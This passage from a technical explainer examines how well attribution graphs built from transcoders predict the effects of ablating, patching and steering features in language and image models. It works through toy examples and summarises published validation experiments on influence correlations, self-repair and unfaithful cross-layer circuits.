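Suppose F2 has a JumpReLU threshold of 2. Its pre-activation on the prompt is 3, so it is on, and the graph looks the same as before. Ablating F1 (setting it to zero and rerunning the model) leaves F2 with only the 1 from R, which is below the threshold, so F2 switches off. F3 rises to 4 and is now the only feature contributing to Y, which falls to 4. The path sum gives 6 because it still includes 1 × 2 from F2. Edges don't show how close a feature is to its threshold, so a reader can't tell from the graph that F2 will switch off.

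Removing a feature can also switch on inactive ones. Suppose a feature F4 receives +1 from T and −2 from F1, and has a per-unit weight of 2 into Y. Its pre-activation is −1, so it is missing from the graph. Without F1, its pre-activation rises to 1 and it adds 2 to Y. This offsets the drop from removing F1, so Y stays at 8. Someone who ran this experiment might conclude that F1 contributes nothing to Y.

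Removing a feature also changes the normalization. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If removing F1 made the stream 10% smaller, the model would divide by a number 10% smaller, and Y would be 6/0.9 ≈ 6.7.

| What reacts to the removal of F1 | Y | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Only F2 and F3, which stay on | 6 | −2 |
| F2 switches off | 4 | −4 |
| F4 switches on | 8 | 0 |
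| The final normalization adjusts | 6.7 | −1.3 |

Hanna and Ameisen note that changing a feature can also change attention patterns, which these graphs leave out. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", presumably because induction heads attend to the token after the earlier "Aunt". The graph has direct edges from the "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit but doesn't show why the heads attended there. Changing the features on the first "Aunt" could therefore destroy the prediction even if the graph gives them almost no influence.

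Finally, the transcoders may reach the right output by a different mechanism from the MLPs they replace. In that case, even a change too small to switch any gate can have a different effect from the one influence predicts.

### Patching a cross-layer feature

Ablating a feature in a per-layer transcoder only requires subtracting its decoder vector, times its activation, from the output of one MLP. A cross-layer feature contributes to many MLP outputs, and subtracting all its contributions during a run can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature accounts for 1 unit of output in layer 2 and 1 in layer 3, and in the original model layer 3 produces its unit in response to layer 2's. Removing the unit from layer 2 already makes layer 3 produce 1 less. Subtracting the feature's unit from layer 3 as well brings the total reduction to 3, although the feature accounted for only 2.

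Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and change the feature's contribution to each recorded MLP output in that range.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these new values, and let the later MLPs respond freely.

They also keep the attention patterns at their recorded values throughout, so these experiments can't reveal effects through attention.

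The choice of range can reverse the result. For example, F1 might be in layer 1 and F2 and F3 in layer 2. If the range ends at layer 1, F2 and F3 respond and Y falls to 6. If it ends at layer 2, the patch holds their outputs at the old values, so only F1's direct effect of −1 disappears and Y rises to 9.

Iterative patching recomputes the features inside the range, so F2 and F3 could respond there too. But the transcoders, rather than the original MLPs, would produce these responses, and errors accumulate as the procedure repeatedly encodes and decodes. Ameisen and colleagues consider iterative patching less suitable for checking a graph.

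A drawback of constrained patching is that it confirms direct edges almost automatically. With attention frozen, the edge from F1 to F2 comes from fixed vectors. If the patch ends at the layer where F2 takes its input, removing F1 has to lower F2's pre-activation by about 2, whether or not the graph is a good explanation of the model. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's logit. Inhibiting A will inhibit B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, so the real test of the graph is whether C and the token's logit also fall.

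### Steering harder than zero

Setting a feature to zero (ablation) often changes the output too little to measure, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently multiply its activation by a negative number instead, which they call steering. Multiplying by M changes the activation by (M − 1) times its original value, so a multiplier of −1 changes it twice as much as ablation does, and a multiplier of −5 changes it six times as much.

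In the "DAG" acronym graph, steering the "say _A" group at −1 had only a minor effect on the logit, while steering it at −5 had a clear effect. The small effect at −1 is consistent with the graph, because the "say _A" group contains only one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and acts on the logit through the "say DA_" features. The effect at −5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the change is far outside the feature's normal range, where the linear prediction may no longer apply.

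The original six-node graph, with every threshold at zero, shows how badly this can go:

| Multiplier on F1 | F1 | F2 | F3 | Actual Y | Y from the path sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 (ablation) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| −1 | −4 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| −5 | −20 | 0 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

F2 can't fall below zero, so F1's positive path stops contributing. The two inhibitory paths keep reversing, and at −5 they push Y well above its original value. An experimenter who tried only −5 would conclude that F1 normally lowers the logit, although ablation shows that F1 raises it. Testing several strengths, including zero, is safer.

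### Ablating every feature on 20 prompts

Ameisen and colleagues tested influence on a sample of 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in turn, using constrained patching over different layer ranges, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting output distribution and the unmodified model's. On a logarithmic scale, influence on the logits predicted this divergence best, followed by the weight of the direct edge into the logit and then the feature's activation. This supports using influence to decide which nodes to keep, since the longer paths carry real information about the model.

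A second experiment, also on 20 prompts, ablated each source feature in its own layer and the next two, and measured the change in the activation of later target features as a proportion of their original activation. The average Spearman correlation between this change and the source's influence on the target was 0.72. (Spearman correlation compares rankings and is 1 when they agree completely.) Scatter plots for three of the graphs show few pairs with high influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

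The figure of 0.72 is encouraging but difficult to interpret. Some of the agreement is automatic because the patch holds the MLP outputs in its range fixed, so nearby targets receive little besides direct effects. But a cross-layer feature can contribute to every later layer, and the patch removes its contribution from only three, which should make the agreement worse for distant targets.

Influence also has errors unrelated to the replacement model. In the six-node graph, it ranks the features in the order F2, F1, F3. Ablating them changes Y by 6, 2 and 3 respectively, so the correct order is F2, F3, F1. The Spearman correlation is 0.5, even though total effects predict all three changes exactly. Part of the gap between 0.72 and 1 may therefore come from ignoring cancellation, and signed total effects might have done better.

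The test doesn't distinguish a feature that raised its target from one that lowered it by the same amount, because Ameisen and colleagues took the absolute value of each change to match influence, which has no sign.

### The same test on image generators

Mazur and colleagues ran a similar experiment with per-layer transcoders on the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. For each of 86 graphs, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated each at its own token position, and measured how much the other features' pre-activations changed. They used the original model and let attention and normalization change in response, so in this respect the test is harder than the one on language models. They later repeated the experiment on two other image generators.

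| Model and targets | Graphs | Mean Spearman | Median Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 schnell, image features | 51 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1 schnell, text features | 35 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1 dev, image features | 80 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 80 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The result also holds for FLUX.1 schnell, a very different kind of model, though the correlations are lower, ranging from 0.32 to 0.90 across individual graphs. The mean Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to the largest effects, was 0.77 for image features and 0.74 for text features. Influence identified the strongest interactions well. Among weaker pairs with about the same influence, the actual effects could differ by a factor of ten or more, so a small difference in influence is weak evidence of a difference in effect.

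The 86 targets came from the researchers' own case studies, and this comparison also used absolute values.

A more practical test asks whether a graph helps someone choose what to change. Mazur and colleagues returned to objects that the model draws in red despite a request for another color. They suppressed the red feature plus three others, which they chose in different ways, using a multiplier of −80. A vision-language model then judged the images whose unmodified version was red. Each cell gives the percentage of objects that took the requested color, followed by the percentage that were no longer recognizable:

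| How they chose the three extra features | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | SD3.5-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra features | 21.6 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 2.4 | 22.2 / 0.0 |
| Activation on the prompt | 52.3 / 0.0 | 19.3 / 42.2 | 36.4 / 1.0 |
| Contrast with neutral text | 17.1 / 82.0 | 22.9 / 77.1 | 24.2 / 63.6 |
| Co-activation across 48 prompts | 72.1 / 18.0 | 62.7 / 31.3 | 41.4 / 57.6 |
| Attribution graph | 79.3 / 13.5 | 81.9 / 7.2 | 65.7 / 33.3 |

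Selecting features with the graph gave the highest success rate on all three models. Its advantage over co-activation was large on two of them but not statistically significant on FLUX.1 schnell. This is good evidence that the graphs contain causal information that co-activation misses. But the multiplier was so extreme that the experiment provides little evidence about the size of any edge, and on SD3.5-medium, changing the features selected with the graph still destroyed a third of the objects.

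### Evidence about direction

No large-scale study seems to have compared signed predictions with signed changes yet. The available evidence comes from case studies and from experiments on groups of features.

The clearest case is addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, the graph shows one pathway that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the whole last-digit pathway weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning suggests 92. The downstream effects went in the expected direction, which constrained patching doesn't guarantee, but the graph was not enough to determine the exact answer.

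These results probably look somewhat better than they should. In the acronym experiments, Ameisen and colleagues chose, for each group of features, the patching range that suppressed the logit most. They describe their validation as "very coarse" because they typically changed several features at once and checked only the direction of the effects.

Birardi and Paulo let attention change in response to the swaps in their experiments on Gemma-2-2B, so a success is harder to dismiss as automatic. Besides running the full set of swaps between states, they tried to make the model answer "Austin" on prompts about 49 states other than Texas. Their automatically labeled groups of features succeeded for 40 states, and human-labeled groups succeeded for 38. Random features never succeeded. The most influential features succeeded for at most 6 states, even with about 100 features per swap and up to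 2.9 times as much total influence as the labeled groups.

The results for the labeled groups are best cases, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each swap and searched for a strength that worked. Yang and colleagues apply a related idea to vision-language models by copying feature values from one circuit into another and checking whether the behavior transfers.

Signed total effects have done well at selecting groups of neurons. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues scored neurons by their signed effect on the choice of verb in a linearized copy of the model, and tested the selection in the original model on held-out sentences. The model kept nearly its full preference for the correct verb when all but the top 200 or so neurons were set to their average values. Setting those 200 to their average values instead removed nearly all of the preference.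 This validates the selection as a whole, but a few neurons with the wrong sign could go unnoticed.

Circuits small enough for a person to read may be much less faithful to the full model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted in earlier work on sparse features had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where the full model scores 1.

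### Self-repair after an ablation

The F4 example is a simple case of self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a missing one. McGrath and colleagues observed this in experiments on Chinchilla. Ameisen and colleagues mention self-repair as a possible reason for a weak ablation effect, since components that were inactive before the ablation could dampen the change.

Self-repair would produce pairs with high influence and little measured effect, and the three published scatter plots show few of these. But the procedure prevents some kinds of repair. Freezing the attention patterns stops heads from attending to different positions, and fixing the MLP outputs stops any compensation within the patched layers. The tests therefore probably underestimate how much an unrestricted model would recover.

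Mazur and colleagues let their model compensate for changes and still found a correlation of 0.68 for image features, so the predictions there evidently remain informative despite self-repair. But they measured effects on individual features, and compensation could still build up between those features and the final image.

### Errors that grow with depth

Ameisen and colleagues also compared the local replacement model with the original model by making the same change to both at one token position and tracking how it spread. The changes included altering an earlier feature, adding a random direction to the residual stream and adding a feature's encoder vector. They kept attention patterns frozen in both models.

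One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8 (it is 1 when they point in the same direction), and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so nearly all of this error is in the direction of the response, not its size. Over later layers the direction drifted gradually, while the size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization factors cause the errors in size. When these factors are not frozen, the model rescales the stream at each layer, which limits how far a disturbance can grow.

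The author of *One Nonlinearity Left* tried to separate the effects of normalization and gates. This was one person's experiment on the post's small toy transcoder, which has 96 features per layer and no attention. The author reversed the sign of one feature in layer 1 and compared the graph's prediction with a rerun, once with normalization free to adjust and once with it frozen:

| Layers after the change | Cosine similarity | Error | Error with normalization frozen |
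|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.796 | 0.370 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.601 |
| 6 | 0.483 | 0.772 | 0.736 |

One layer after the changed feature, the prediction is exact if normalization is frozen, which again confirms direct edges automatically. Two or more layers after it, freezing normalization removes only 5% to 7% of the error. The rest comes from gates, because about 20 of the 96 features in each layer crossed their thresholds.

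The linear graph's inability to represent gate switching can't explain the mismatch that Ameisen and colleagues found, although the post presents it as an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues let gates switch in the replacement model, so their mismatch must come from normalization or from transcoders that respond differently from the original MLPs. The toy has no original MLPs to compare with, so it can't show this kind of error. A path sum in a real model is subject to both this error and the error from gate switching, which suggests that it would predict large changes less well than the replacement model does.

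The toy model may also exaggerate gate switching. About 40% of its features were active, whereas roughly 1 in 100,000 features is active on a given token in the largest transcoder of the 18-layer model.

### The right output by a different mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) constructs a case where a transcoder reproduces the original model's output through a different computation. The original model takes the absolute value of each input separately. The training data repeats one point whose first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. Because training favors sparse activity, the transcoder learns a single feature, absent from the original model, that activates on this point and produces all three outputs at once.

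Suppose this feature's activation is

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

and it adds its activation to each of the three outputs. On the special point the activation is 1, and all the outputs are correct. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the activation also falls to 0.9 and takes all three outputs with it. In the original model only the first output would change. An attribution graph for this point would contain effects of x₁ on the other two outputs that don't exist, with no reconstruction error to reveal the problem.

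The two mechanisms have different Jacobians (matrices of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input). Olah therefore adds a penalty for the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's, which removes the memorized feature in this example. Real models may need a looser match, because features that share neurons blur the derivatives. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

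Addition may be a real example of a related problem. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show a separate lookup feature for each kind of input pair. These features can give the right answer on each prompt without capturing the structure that connects the prompts.

Cross-layer transcoders can also mislead because one feature can contribute directly to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* and a blog post on the same work demonstrate this on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The network's first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer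 features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that supplied the final answer directly. Cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer in the real network, but a graph from this transcoder does not contain that connection. A per-layer transcoder did find the second step.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one, so compared with the penalty for a feature with one vector, the penalty is about √N times as large for a single feature with N equally long vectors and would be about N times as large for N separate features. The shorter paths in cross-layer graphs may therefore sometimes be missing steps.

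In cross-layer graphs of Gemma-2-2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all of the contribution to the top logit, while in per-layer graphs the contribution built up steadily with depth. On the text of the MIT software license, per-layer transcoders revealed features that promote present-tense verbs. Steering these features at −0.7 changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and the same features also worked on an invented license. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph, so that graph made the model look as if it had simply memorized the text.

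The steering result suggests that the verb features are real, but nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the post acknowledges that the cross-layer account could be correct there. Ameisen and colleagues also found that both designs matched the original model's responses about equally well in direction. As a more decisive experiment, the post proposes blocking what one layer passes to the next for a single suspected feature. If the behavior breaks, the later layer was using the feature to compute something new, and the graph needs a node for that step. Otherwise, the later layer was only repeating the feature.
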